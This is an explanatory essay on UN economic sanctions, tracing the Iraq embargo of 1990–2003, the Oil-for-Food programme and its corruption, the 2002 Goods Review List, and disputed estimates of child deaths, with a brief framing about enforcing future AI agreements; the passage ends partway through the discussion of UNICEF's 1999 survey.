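# From trade embargoes to targeted financial sanctions: the Iraq embargo, its replacement, and the lessons for enforcing AI agreements

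## What sanctions are meant to do, and to whom

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel by which a state or an international body tries to influence, weaken or condemn another state, a group or a person. The party that imposes them is called the sender, and the party whose conduct they are meant to affect is called the target. Sanctions are stronger than diplomatic protest but stop short of military force. The League of Nations used them against Italy in the 1930s, and the United Nations used them against the white-minority government of Rhodesia from 1966 and against Iraq from 1990. The broadest sanctions cut off nearly all of a country's trade. Since the mid-1990s the UN has turned to measures against named people, firms and goods, largely because the embargo on Iraq harmed ordinary Iraqis. Governments that one day agree on limits to AI development would face the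 same problem, since they would need a penalty that affects the people who decide to break the limits.

### The Security Council's power and who carries it out

The UN's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of its Charter. The Security Council has fifteen member states, five of them permanent members with a veto. It first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to choose measures "not involving the use of armed force". The text, reprinted in the UN's repertory of Council practice, mentions completely or partly interrupting economic relations, cutting transport and communications, and severing diplomatic ties, but does not use the word "sanctions". The measures still bind every member state, as *The United Nations Sanctions Policy and International Law* points out, and the Council alone decides whether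 a threat exists.

Wallensteen (2000), in *A Century of Economic Sanctions*, observed that the Security Council veto ruled out UN sanctions against a major power, so the UN could sanction only smaller countries on which the permanent members could agree.

The Council addresses its resolutions to states, because it holds no accounts that it could freeze and runs no customs posts. In June 1998, for example, it ordered all states except Angola to freeze any funds in their territory that belonged to UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. A commercial bank answers to the law of the country it operates in, so each government has to turn the order into a statute, decree or regulation that forbids the bank to release the money. The bank's compliance staff then have to work out which accounts and payments the rule covers. In the Angolan case, as in most others of the 1990s, a committee of all the Council's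 members monitored compliance and could approve exceptions.

*UN Targeted Sanctions*, a briefing from the UN Sanctions and Mediation Project, describes how governments sometimes write broader rules than a UN resolution requires, and how firms apply those rules more broadly still. A bank that cannot tell whether a payment would benefit a sanctioned person may refuse all business with anyone in the country, a practice known as de-risking. A narrow resolution can therefore lead to something close to a financial boycott of a whole population.

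States also impose sanctions without the Council. Gkagkatsis (2025), in *Sanctions and the International Constitution*, calls Article 41 measures the Council's most used enforcement tool but stresses that the Council has no monopoly on sanctions, unlike a national government, which has one on legitimate force. Regional or single-state sanctions accompany about 90 percent of UN cases, according to *UN Targeted Sanctions*, and often precede the UN's. Targets tend not to distinguish between the senders, so it is hard to tell afterwards which sender's measures had which effect.

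### Embargo, targeted sanction, freeze

A comprehensive embargo bans nearly all trade and financial dealings with a whole country, usually with exceptions for food and medicine. In May 1994, the UN Security Council imposed one on Haiti, where military officers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The trade ban exempted medical supplies and food. The Council has not imposed a new comprehensive embargo since that year.

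Targeted sanctions apply only to named people and firms, or to particular goods or sectors. Around 2000 many people called them "smart sanctions", by analogy with precision weapons. The measures against UNITA are an early example. The Council embargoed arms and petroleum in 1993, added a travel ban on senior officials and their adult relatives in 1997, and in 1998 prohibited imports of Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate.

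An asset freeze bars anyone from dealing with a listed party's property or supplying funds to that party, but the party still owns the property. A party is listed when it is formally named as subject to sanctions. In 1993, for example, the Council froze funds belonging to the Haitian state or to the officers who had seized it. The state still owned its money, although the officers could no longer use it, and later that year the Council allowed Aristide or his prime minister to request the release of the funds.

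The terms describe individual measures, so one country can be under several at once. Haiti's rulers had their assets frozen, and a year later an embargo covered the whole population as well.

### The reasoning behind an embargo

An embargo is meant to turn economic pain in a population into political pressure on its rulers. Rudolf (2007), in *Sanctions in International Relations*, describes what he calls the classical model: prices rise, goods run short, firms lose business and unemployment grows, until a calculating government decides that the policy is not worth the loss of domestic support. This works only if the economy suffers, citizens blame their ruler for it and can act on that blame, and the ruler would rather yield than repress them.

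Economic damage is the easiest part to achieve, but it is not automatic. According to Rudolf, the target must have a small economy that depends heavily on foreign trade, has few currency reserves and cannot easily find other buyers and suppliers, and its main trading partners must join in. The target can also adapt over time. When the white-minority government of Ian Smith declared Rhodesia independent of Britain in 1965, the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that it would capitulate within "weeks". Wallensteen notes that Smith stepped down 14 years later. Economies under embargo find substitutes, and the adjustment creates people who profit from the embargo, such as manufacturers who no longer face foreign competition and smugglers with friends in the regime.

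Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and a founder of peace research, questioned whether citizens harmed by sanctions would blame their ruler. His 1967 article, *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, drew on Rhodesia for examples but aimed at a general theory. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes his verdict that the probable effectiveness of sanctions is "generally, negative". He argued that highly public sanctions stimulate nationalism in the target country and so strengthen resistance, a point that *Economic Coercion in World Politics* (1979) endorsed. When sanctions lower everyone's living standards, the government can blame a foreign enemy, and if it controls the media, it can present a measure against its policy as a measure against the nation.

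Galtung later thought he saw the same thing in Yugoslavia, which was under a UN embargo during the Bosnian war. In *Economic sanctions* (2006), which he first wrote in 1993 after conversations in the region, he reported that the democratic opposition agreed with Slobodan Milošević's government that the sanctions were unjust, though it strongly disagreed with the government on other matters. These were one visitor's impressions of a conflict on which he held strong views, but they fit Rudolf's later reading of the research, in which the government managed to blame the sanctions for many of the country's problems.

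Galtung's mechanism has held up better than his choice of Rhodesia as an example. His article came out in April 1967, months after the UN made its sanctions on Rhodesia mandatory, and the sanctions lasted until the end of 1979, shortly before majority rule. According to Rudolf, the political scientist David Baldwin argues that they helped bring about majority rule by giving the opposition legitimacy and leaving the white minority less able to bear the cost of a civil war. Others give most of the credit to the guerrillas and to South African pressure. Gerald Schneider, who reassessed the article using sanctions from 1949 to 2023, calls Galtung's evaluation of Rhodesia contentious and suggests that the poor results of sanctions during the Cold War partly explain his pessimism. Schneider does find support for another of Galtung's hypotheses, that sanctions by multilateral organizations work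 better than those by single states.

Even if citizens blame the ruler, they still need some way to act. People who spend their days looking for food have little time for politics, and those with the most political energy may simply leave, as many of the Yugoslav middle class did. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, describe how authoritarian governments push the losses onto their opponents and reward their supporters, so that the ruler may end up stronger than before. South Africa's apartheid government, by contrast, answered to white voters, who felt the isolation. Rudolf credits the sanctions, many of them the private decisions of banks and investors, with an important contribution to the end of apartheid. The theory behind embargoes is therefore most plausible for countries with elections, but by Wallensteen's count, every target of UN sanctions in the 1990s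 was an authoritarian or totalitarian regime.

The last step is the ruler's own choice. If the sender demands that he resign or give up a policy his power rests on, he may prefer almost any economic loss to the country over complying. Officials who fear for their lives if they give in will gamble on holding out. The demand therefore matters as much as the economic harm. Yugoslavia's government did eventually yield. The sanctions, above all the lack of hard currency, gave Milošević a reason to press the Bosnian Serbs to settle in 1995, even without a popular revolt. But he had also suffered military setbacks, and the Dayton peace agreement left him in office and even made him a partner in the peace.

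### Going straight to the ruler

Targeted sanctions try to produce that result on purpose. If hardship among citizens so rarely becomes pressure on the ruler, the sender can freeze the ruler's own money instead and let him weigh that loss against his policy. Rudolf traces the idea to a pluralist model of politics, in which total damage to the economy matters less than damage to particular people. Targeting doesn't depend on citizens blaming anyone or organizing. It also spares them, at least in principle, which was its ethical appeal after Iraq.

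The new chain is shorter, but it has its own weak points. First, the sender has to know whom to list. This was fairly simple in Haiti, where a handful of well-known officers had seized power. Wallensteen contrasts them with leaders such as Smith, who spoke for most white Rhodesians. If sanctions remove or weaken a leader like that, the group may replace him with someone more hardline.

A freeze also works only if the people on the list have assets that the sender can reach. A ruler with a villa in France and an account in Zurich is more exposed than one who keeps his wealth at home. Wallensteen expected freezes to work best on very corrupt regimes with close ties to world finance, such as Mobutu's Zaire and Suharto's Indonesia. He expected little of travel and visa bans against Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi, who had no great wish to visit Western countries and drew support at home from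 their hostility to the West. Because money can be moved, a freeze has to come quickly and in many financial centres together, some of which would rather keep the business. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that threatening sanctions generally works better than imposing them. That is harder to apply to freezes, because a threat gives owners time to empty their accounts, whereas threatening a trade ban loses the sender relatively little leverage.

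Finally, the ruler has to value the assets more than the policy, which targeting does not guarantee. A ruler who would let his country grow poor to stay in power may well give up his foreign account too, and if he controls a treasury, he can use it to compensate himself and his friends. Personal sanctions may also make a settlement harder to reach. Wallensteen imagined a listed leader asking whether the measures against him would end if he gave way, and compared this to war crimes tribunals, where fear of what comes next can be a reason to hold out.

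In practice, senders often target the people around the ruler. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think it is more important to target key supporters and close family than the leader himself. Some scholars would also target influential people who have no part in the policy, on the model of South Africa's white business community. Either choice brings back, on a smaller scale, the links that targeting was supposed to remove. For the sanctions to work, a businessman whose account is frozen must blame the president rather than the sender, and have some way to make the president listen. Rhodesia's white tobacco growers were among those hurt most by the trade sanctions, but they stayed loyal to Smith.

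### Coerce, constrain, signal

So far the sender has wanted to coerce the target, meaning to make it change its conduct. Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish two other purposes. A sender may want to constrain the target by limiting its means to engage in the conduct, even if the target still wants to. Or the sender may want to signal to the target, and to anyone else tempted to do the same, that the conduct breaches a norm.

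Constraint depends much less on what the target wants. Freezing the account a rebel commander uses to buy rifles hinders him whether or not he values the money more than the war. Biersteker and van Bergeijk therefore recommend constraint for groups such as al-Qaeda, whose members will endure almost any hardship. The embargo on Iraq looks more successful when judged as a constraint, since in Rudolf's assessment it kept the government from rearming, although it did not topple Saddam Hussein.

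The idea of sanctions as a signal goes back at least to Galtung. Nossal (1989) points out that Galtung used "expressive" behaviour in 1959 to mean the release of tension in a conflict, and that by 1967 he meant a clear signal to everyone. A signal can work on people who reject the norm behind it. Some financiers of terrorism whom the Council listed felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbours still shunned them.

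A sanction can serve several purposes and succeed at only some of them. Freezing the assets of a man who pays for bombings may fail to change his mind but still leave the bombers short of cash. Biersteker and van Bergeijk claim that sanctions over nuclear weapons have not always stopped the countries they targeted, but have deterred others from starting similar programmes. This is plausible but very hard to check, since nobody can observe a programme that a government decided against. Wallensteen was sceptical about this kind of deterrence. He noted that arms embargoes in one African war did not stop leaders in neighbouring countries from pursuing their own wars, and argued that sanctions deter onlookers only if they have a good record of changing their targets' conduct. If he is right, sanctions that repeatedly fail to coerce their targets will also lose their force as signals to others.

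With three purposes to choose from, a government whose sanctions have changed nothing may also be tempted to say that it only meant to send a message. Wallensteen saw something similar in officials who defended sanctions by pointing to how well they had imposed them. He preferred to hold senders to the demands they made at the outset. That test is probably too strict for sanctions openly adopted to deny somebody weapons or money, but a purpose that a government claims only after the original one has failed should count for very little.

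## The embargo on Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council imposed an embargo to make Iraq withdraw and to restore Kuwait's government. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The embargo is hard to judge by these original aims, because a war achieved both within seven months and the Council then kept the sanctions for a different purpose.

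### From Kuwait to disarmament

UN Security Council Resolution 661 (1990) required all states to refuse goods from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop their nationals from selling anything there, and withhold funds from the Iraqi government and from businesses in either place. It exempted medical supplies, but it exempted food only "in humanitarian circumstances", which the Council did not define. In September, Resolution 666 (1990) added that states could ship food only after the Council, or a new committee of all its members, had determined that such circumstances existed.

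The Council soon added a naval blockade and a ban on flights, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait. In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing, and by the end of February it had driven the Iraqi army out. The embargo had run for little more than five months when the bombing started, so nobody knows whether it would have worked with more time.

In April the Council set the terms of a ceasefire and tied the sanctions to them. Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, anything it could use to build a nuclear weapon, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. A new UN Special Commission would inspect the sites and supervise the destruction of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic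 Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. Monitoring would continue afterwards to stop Iraq from restarting its weapons programmes.

The same resolution loosened the trade ban. States now only had to notify the committee of food shipments, and their exporters could send other essential civilian goods if no committee member objected. But Iraq had very little money to pay for these imports, because it still could not sell its oil and other governments had frozen its money abroad.

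The ban on Iraqi exports would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The arms embargo would stay until the Council decided otherwise. Neither had an expiry date, so any permanent member could keep the export ban in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had complied. Iraq gained nothing under the resolution for partial compliance. It would have no more right to sell oil after destroying nine-tenths of its missiles than after destroying none, which weakened its incentive to take each step.

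### Oil for food

A UN mission that visited Iraq in March 1991 warned of a catastrophe that could include epidemic and famine. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *About the Programme*, the Council offered in August and September 1991 to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to pay for relief, and Iraq declined. In *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* (The Nation, 2001), the peace researcher David Cortright reports that Baghdad called the offer a violation of its sovereignty. The Washington Institute, an American policy institute, said the key issue was who would control the oil money.

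The Council made a better offer in April 1995, and Iraq at first refused that too. It agreed to talk in January 1996 and signed an agreement with the UN in May. The Congressional Research Service (2004) attributes the change to the government's fear of unrest after living standards fell dramatically. This was the closest the embargo came to working as the classical theory predicts, since hardship among citizens did frighten the rulers into yielding. But it took almost six years, and the rulers gave up only their objection to a relief programme.

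UN Security Council Resolution 986 (1995) allowed Iraq to sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days. Buyers paid the full price into an escrow account, where the UN held the money until agreed conditions were met. The Iraqi government could order goods against the balance but never held the cash. The first oil left Iraq in December 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997.

The Compensation Fund, which paid people, companies and governments for their losses from the invasion, received 30 percent of the oil revenue until December 2000 and 25 percent after that, according to the UN Compensation Commission. After the change, $59 of every $100 in oil sales paid for goods that the Iraqi government ordered for central and southern Iraq, and $13 went to the three northern governorates, where the UN ran the programme itself. The Compensation Fund received $25, and the rest covered the UN's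 costs ($2.20) and weapons inspections (80 cents).

The original ceiling allowed only $2 billion in oil sales every six months, and about two-thirds of that was for humanitarian goods. For the 27 million people the UN later counted in the programme, the humanitarian share came to roughly $100 per person per year for food, medicine and repairs to public services. After a year the Secretary-General found that the programme was not meeting Iraqis' needs. The Council raised the ceiling to $5.26 billion in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999. In the second half of 2000 Iraq earned nearly $10 billion from oil, and Cortright argued that this was hardly an oil embargo any more.

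Iraq had sold about $65 billion of oil under the programme by the time war stopped the exports in March 2003, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. Suppliers had delivered about $31 billion of goods by November 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, an overview of the programme and the later investigations, reports that observers generally agree the programme substantially eased the suffering but did not end it.

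### One contract, from order to payment

The bombing in 1991 had destroyed most of Iraq's power plants and disabled many of its water and sewage systems, so pumps and treatment equipment were among the country's greatest needs. Suppose that in 1997 an Iraqi ministry wanted new pumps for a water-treatment plant near Basra. Eitel (1996), the committee's chairman, set out the steps for buying them in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman*.

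The government first had to include the pumps in the list of goods attached to its distribution plan. Once the Secretary-General had approved the plan, the ministry could negotiate a contract with, say, a French manufacturer. The French mission to the UN had to submit the contract to the committee on the manufacturer's behalf and state which border crossing the pumps would pass through. UN staff then checked the price and confirmed that pumps were on the list and that the escrow account held enough money.

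The application then went to the committee. For food and medicine, members had two working days to object, and an objection could stop only the payment from the escrow account, so an exporter could still ship if it found the money elsewhere. For pumps, members had seven days and could also forbid the shipment. If nobody objected in time, the application passed. No deadline applied once a member objected, so a single member could delay a contract indefinitely, according to *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002) in the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED.

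If the contract passed, Iraq's central bank asked the bank that held the escrow account to open a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. The manufacturer shipped the pumps, and inspectors checked them at the border. The inspectors could hold the pumps if something looked seriously wrong, and otherwise confirmed their arrival within 24 hours. The manufacturer presented the committee's letter and the inspectors' confirmation to the bank, and the bank paid, so the oil buyer's money reached the manufacturer without passing through the Iraqi government.

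In the committee, the United States and Britain put holds on hundreds of contracts because they suspected that the goods had military as well as civilian uses, according to MEMRI (2005), a Washington institute that follows Middle Eastern affairs. The suspicion was plausible for some goods, such as chlorine, which disinfects drinking water but has also been used as a chemical weapon. But the procedure favoured delay, because a member had more to fear from letting through something dangerous than from delaying a harmless pump. A hold on one component could also make others useless, since a pump can't run without a motor, or the motor without electricity.

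The programme paid foreign suppliers but gave the government no cash for Iraqi labour or produce. Iraqi farmers could not sell their wheat to the programme and had to compete with the imported flour it handed out. In 2001, Cortright was still asking for cash to buy from local producers. The Council allowed such purchases only in March 2003, after the invasion had begun.

### How the government protected itself

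The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Oil-for-Food Programme Background Note and Answers to Recent Questions* (2003) describes a ration system in which some 44,000 private agents handed out a monthly food basket to every resident. Sixty percent of the population depended on the basket entirely. The office presents this as an achievement, with some reason, since by its figures the basket's nutritional value doubled between 1996 and 2002. But the Iraqi government ran the distribution in most of the country, so an embargo that was supposed to turn citizens against their ruler had made him their main supplier of food. It is hard to measure how many Iraqis kept quiet for fear of losing their rations, but families that relied on the state for food had an obvious reason to avoid trouble with it.

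Out of respect for Iraq's sovereignty, the Council also let the government choose whom to trade with. The office pointed this out when critics complained that contracts went to Saddam Hussein's friends. This choice let the regime collect bribes from its trading partners. A company that wanted Iraqi oil could pay the UN the approved price and secretly pay the regime a little extra. A company that wanted to sell to Iraq could add 10 percent to its price, collect the full amount from the escrow account, and pass the 10 percent to the regime. The bribe then came out of money reserved for Iraqis' food and medicine.

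The UN staff who examined the contracts were supposed to check for inflated prices. In its 2003 note, the office defended the programme's oversight by saying that all committee members received copies of the contracts. This was a weak defence, because a contract shows the price but not the side payment. The committee members who were most active in holding up contracts were also looking for weapons rather than inflated prices.

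An independent inquiry into the programme, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, estimated the regime's illicit income between 1997 and 2003 at $10.2 billion, according to MEMRI. The surcharges on oil ran from 10 to 50 cents a barrel. Even at 50 cents on every one of the 3.4 billion barrels sold through the programme, they would have raised only $1.7 billion. Most of the illicit money therefore came from fees on import contracts and from oil that Iraq smuggled out or sold outside the programme. Iraq sold oil outside the programme to Jordan, Turkey, Syria and Egypt, among others, under trade agreements with governments that the Council had ordered to enforce the embargo.

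The illicit income was small next to the $65 billion in legal sales, but each dollar of it was more useful for the regime's survival. The regime could spend it freely, including on paying security officers or building palaces, whereas the legal money could buy only approved goods.

The Iraqi government also used the programme as leverage against the Council, halting oil exports several times in protest. Cortright reports that oil sales in the first half of 2001 were about $4 billion lower than in the previous six months. Much of the lost income would have paid for food, medicine and repairs. The government's willingness to give it up suggests that the hardship of its people put little pressure on it.

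### The attempt to make the embargo "smart"

By 2001, reports of child deaths had turned much of world opinion against the embargo, and the United States and Britain proposed to change it. Under their plan, as Cortright describes it, Iraq could import civilian goods freely, while weapons would stay banned and goods with possible military uses would still need review. Iraq's oil money would continue to go through the escrow account. Fourteen of the Council's fifteen members were ready to vote for the plan in July 2001, but Russia opposed it and the sponsors shelved it. Cortright attributes Russia's opposition mainly to economic self-interest, since Iraq had promised contracts to Russian oil companies if Russia supported a complete end to the sanctions.

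Iraq opposed the plan too, and withheld its oil in June and July in protest. The plan would have made imports easier for Iraqis, but Baghdad wanted the sanctions lifted altogether, and the plan would have weakened its best argument for that while leaving the UN in control of its income. When the Council adopted a version of the plan a year later, a British government statement in Al Bawaba's *UN revamps sanctions regime on Iraq* (2002) described it as taking away Saddam Hussein's "spurious excuses" for his people's suffering.

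Russia had dropped its opposition by then. In November 2001 the Council approved a draft list of goods that would still need review, and on 14 May 2002 it unanimously adopted the final version in Resolution 1409, with Russia and China among the sponsors. This Goods Review List was 300 pages long, according to the US government's *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. Iraq accepted the new arrangement two days later but still demanded that the sanctions end.

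The UN's press release *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) reprints the new procedure. The contract for the French pumps would now go to technical experts from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the Special Commission's successor, who had ten working days to check the pumps against the list. If the pumps were not on it, or if the experts missed the deadline, the sale could go ahead without any committee member seeing it first. If one part was on the list, only that part went to the committee, and the rest of the contract could proceed. If the committee refused an item, it had to explain why, and the exporter could ask it to reconsider.

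The main change was in who made the decision. The old procedure had also treated silence as approval, but it let any of fifteen governments object for any reason. Syria's ambassador, who voted for the resolution with open reluctance, complained of contracts worth more than $5 billion and of "the blocking for political reasons of contracts". Experts with a written list had less room for politics, but some remained. Russia and Syria abstained when the Council adjusted the list in December 2002.

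The new rules took effect on 30 May 2002, less than ten months before the war, so they never had a proper test. But approval was no longer the only bottleneck. In April 2003, the UN office counted about $7 billion of contracts that had passed every review and were waiting for money. The United Nations (2003) blamed the shortage largely on the Iraqi government, which had kept signing contracts that it knew the account could not cover. But the Council had freed imports while keeping tight control of Iraq's income. Cortright had pointed out in 2001 that the plan did not permit foreign investment or exports other than oil, and an economy can hardly recover without either.

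The label "smart sanctions" fits the plan only loosely. The plan restricted fewer goods than the embargo, but it didn't name any officials or target their personal wealth. The Security Council did not freeze the assets of the fallen regime's senior officials until May 2003, in the resolution that lifted the civilian sanctions.

### Did the embargo disarm Iraq?

Hardship did not remove Saddam Hussein from power before the 2003 invasion, but none of these resolutions demanded that he leave, so this was not a failure by the Council's own standard. The Council did demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, and it took a war to force Iraq out. The remaining question is whether the embargo worked after 1991, when its purpose was disarmament.

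The best-known case that the sanctions worked came from Cortright and his colleague George Lopez. After American forces invaded Iraq and failed to find chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that critics had been wrong about the sanctions, which had helped to destroy Iraq's war machine and its capacity to produce such weapons. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, they credited sanctions with getting Iraq to accept inspections and monitoring and to make concessions over its border with Kuwait. They also credited sanctions with preventing Iraq from rebuilding its defences after the Gulf War and from importing vital materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction. In *'Oil for Food' Worked*, the former American diplomat Dobbins (2004) made a similar claim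 for the relief programme, which he said had fed Iraqis while keeping their ruler from rearming.

The absence of weapons in 2003 is good evidence that something worked, but the embargo was only one of several possible causes. The 1991 war wrecked much of Iraq's army and industry. Inspectors found and destroyed weapons, which a trade ban cannot do. The United States also kept bombing Iraq at intervals through the 1990s. Sanctions may have persuaded Iraq to admit the inspectors, but they did not make it cooperate reliably. Cortright himself wrote of Iraq's "constant falsifications and obstruction".

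The years without inspectors provide the best evidence for separating these causes. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. If inspections alone had kept Iraq disarmed, it should have rearmed substantially in those four years. It did not, which makes it more likely that the controls on money and imports mattered, although Saddam Hussein may also have feared another attack or been waiting for the sanctions to end.

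Because of the controls on money, the regime could freely spend only about a seventh of the roughly $75 billion that legal and illicit sales brought in between late 1996 and early 2003. Without the escrow account it would still have spent much of the rest on food and public services, but it would have had far more left over for weapons. The sanctions therefore probably constrained the regime a good deal. The entry on sanctions in Econlib, an online economics library, is more critical. It counts nearly all UN sanctions as failures and says that those on Iraq caused considerable political backlash. It judges sanctions by their stated objectives, and by that standard disarmament looks like a partial success at best, since the Council never certified that Iraq had complied.

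Even if sanctions did constrain Iraq, the ban on civilian trade may not have been necessary. An arms embargo kept out tanks and missile parts, and the escrow account kept oil money from the regime. Blocking pumps and textbooks did little to help with either task. By adopting the Goods Review List, the Council accepted that it could guard against weapons without examining every civilian purchase. Even the embargo's best-known defenders, Cortright and Lopez (1999), argued that August in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* that the sanctions had achieved their main purposes and that the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed the remaining gains. Two years later Cortright still wanted to keep the military sanctions while easing the civilian ones. His praise for containment in 2004 was consistent with that position, so it supports the whole embargo less than the slogan "sanctions worked" suggests.

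One serious reply is that the line between civilian and military goods is hard to draw. Drawing it for Iraq took 300 pages, and a regime determined to rearm would look for gaps. That justifies inspecting suspicious goods, but hardly a presumption against everything else. A second serious reply is that the escrow account needed Iraq's agreement, which Baghdad withheld until 1996. If the Council had let Iraq sell oil before then, it would have had to give the regime the proceeds or find another way to control them. This defends the ban on oil exports in the early 1990s better than it defends the later holds on imports. By 1997 the regime had accepted outside control of its legal oil income, and it would have paid for every pump the committee delayed with money it could not spend on weapons.

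Officials who defended the sanctions often compared them with doing nothing. James Rubin, a former State Department spokesman, asked what else Washington should have done, "just lift sanctions and hope for the best?" His remarks appear in an article archived by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions. After 2003, others compared the embargo with the invasion. In These Times' *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* notes that the sanctions had few supporters by the late 1990s and became popular once they looked like the alternative to a bloody war. The embargo does well in both comparisons, but neither shows whether narrower sanctions would have contained Iraq with less harm to its people.

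Rubin also said that the United States had known Saddam Hussein was developing weapons. Anyone who believed that could not safely lift the sanctions, however many weapons Iraq had already destroyed. This belief also gave Iraq little reason to cooperate, since a government gains nothing by complying if it expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does. And it meant that the governments enforcing the embargo could not tell how well the embargo was working. From 1998 to 2002 no inspectors were in Iraq to correct them, and in 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

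## What the embargo did to Iraqi civilians, and how the estimates changed

In the 1990s, opponents of the embargo said it had killed half a million Iraqi children. The claim helped turn opinion against sanctions on whole countries, but the number was probably far too high. Surveys done after 2003 show no large, lasting rise in child deaths under the embargo. There is much better evidence that Iraqis lost most of their income, ate poorly and had less clean water.

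### Counting deaths by asking mothers

Iraq's registers of births and deaths were too incomplete in the 1990s to show how many children were dying, so researchers had to rely on birth-history surveys. In these surveys, interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask women of childbearing age when each of their live-born children was born, whether the child is still alive and, if not, when the child died. One round of interviews can therefore yield death rates for many past years.

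The usual measure is the under-five death rate, the number of children per 1,000 live births who die before they turn five. Many children in a survey are still under five, so researchers calculate the risk of death at each age and combine these into one rate.

The method depends on what mothers say and what interviewers write down. Mothers sometimes leave out children who died, especially long ago. The demographer Dyson (2006), in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, explains that interviewers can reduce such omissions by first asking how many children a woman has borne and how many are alive. This commits the woman to a number of deaths before the detailed questions begin. An interviewer can also invent a dead baby, which is hard to detect from a completed form.

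### The first estimates

The International Study Team, a group of researchers, made the first national survey in 1991 and visited 9,034 households, according to CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991* (1991). Ascherio and colleagues' *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) estimated from the survey that the under-five death rate rose from about 43 before 1991 to 128 in the first eight months of that year, which meant some 46,900 extra deaths.

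Those eight months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of almost two million people towards the borders, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of the embargo from the effects of these events. The rate rose most in the Kurdish north, where much of the fighting and flight took place. The estimate was also based on 768 reported deaths, many of them undated.

The first very large estimate came in 1995. Sarah Zaidi and a colleague had surveyed households in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. In a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, they reported that the under-five death rate had risen from 33 before the sanctions to about 245, which would mean one child in four dying before the age of five. They estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children.

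After other researchers noticed oddities in the data, Zaidi checked them. According to Dyson and Cetorelli's *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), her teams re-interviewed the mothers in 1996 and 1997, this time with an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer in each team. Many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in 1995, and some of the recorded deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. Zaidi reported this in a second letter in 1997, which the economist Michael Spagat, in Pacific Standard's *The Iraq Sanctions Myth*, calls a retraction. Dyson and Cetorelli call it only a qualification, but even so, there is no good reason to use the 567,000 figure. Cortright noted in The Nation that the press had reported the original number widely and ignored the correction.

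In 1999 Richard Garfield, a public health researcher at Columbia University, estimated child deaths indirectly because he thought no reliable study had measured them since 1991. He used a statistical model based on things that researchers had measured, such as nutrition, water quality and adult literacy. It gave an under-five mortality rate of at least 80 in 1996, twice the pre-war level of 40. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 through 1998* put the extra deaths at a minimum of 100,000 and more likely 227,000. Garfield's summary counts these deaths from August 1991 to March 1998, though some accounts date them from 1990.

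Garfield's method avoided the risk of dishonest interviewers recording false deaths, but it could only estimate how many children would be expected to die in such conditions. If Iraqi families coped better than the model assumed, the estimate would be too high. Garfield later raised his estimate to about 350,000 deaths through 2000 to account for a new UNICEF survey, so the revised figure depends on that survey being sound.

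### How a death rate became "500,000 children"

Between February and May 1999, UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, surveyed about 24,000 households in the centre and south, which Saddam Hussein's government controlled, and roughly 15,000 in the Kurdish north. UNICEF supervised the northern fieldwork itself. In the centre and south, the government supplied the interviewers, who were all women and were either junior doctors or recent medical graduates. UNICEF (1999) defended this by saying it nearly always ran major surveys in partnership with governments.

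Mohamed Ali and Iqbal Shah reported in *The Lancet* in 2000 that under-five mortality in the centre and south had risen from 56 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. In the north it had fallen from 80 to 72. An independent panel of experts had reviewed the underlying survey and found no problems.

Turning a death rate into a number of excess deaths requires an estimate of births and an assumption about what the rate would otherwise have been. *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* (Blacker, Jones and Ali, 2003) makes this calculation for 1991 to 1998 under two assumptions. A rough check can be done with Dyson's birth figures, which imply about 7.1 million births in those eight years, and the survey's average national death rate for the period, 117 per 1,000 births. If the rate had stayed at its 1986–90 level of 63, 54 fewer children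 would have died per 1,000 births. That amounts to about 383,000 extra deaths, close to the published estimate of 380,000.

The second assumption was that child mortality would have kept falling as it had before 1990. The expected rate then averages about 48 over the eight years, and the gap widens to 69. The same multiplication gives about 490,000 excess deaths, compared with the published figure of 480,000. UNICEF's director, Carol Bellamy, had made this kind of comparison in August 1999. The National Catholic Reporter quoted her as saying that if the decline of the 1980s had continued, "there would have been half a million fewer deaths of children".

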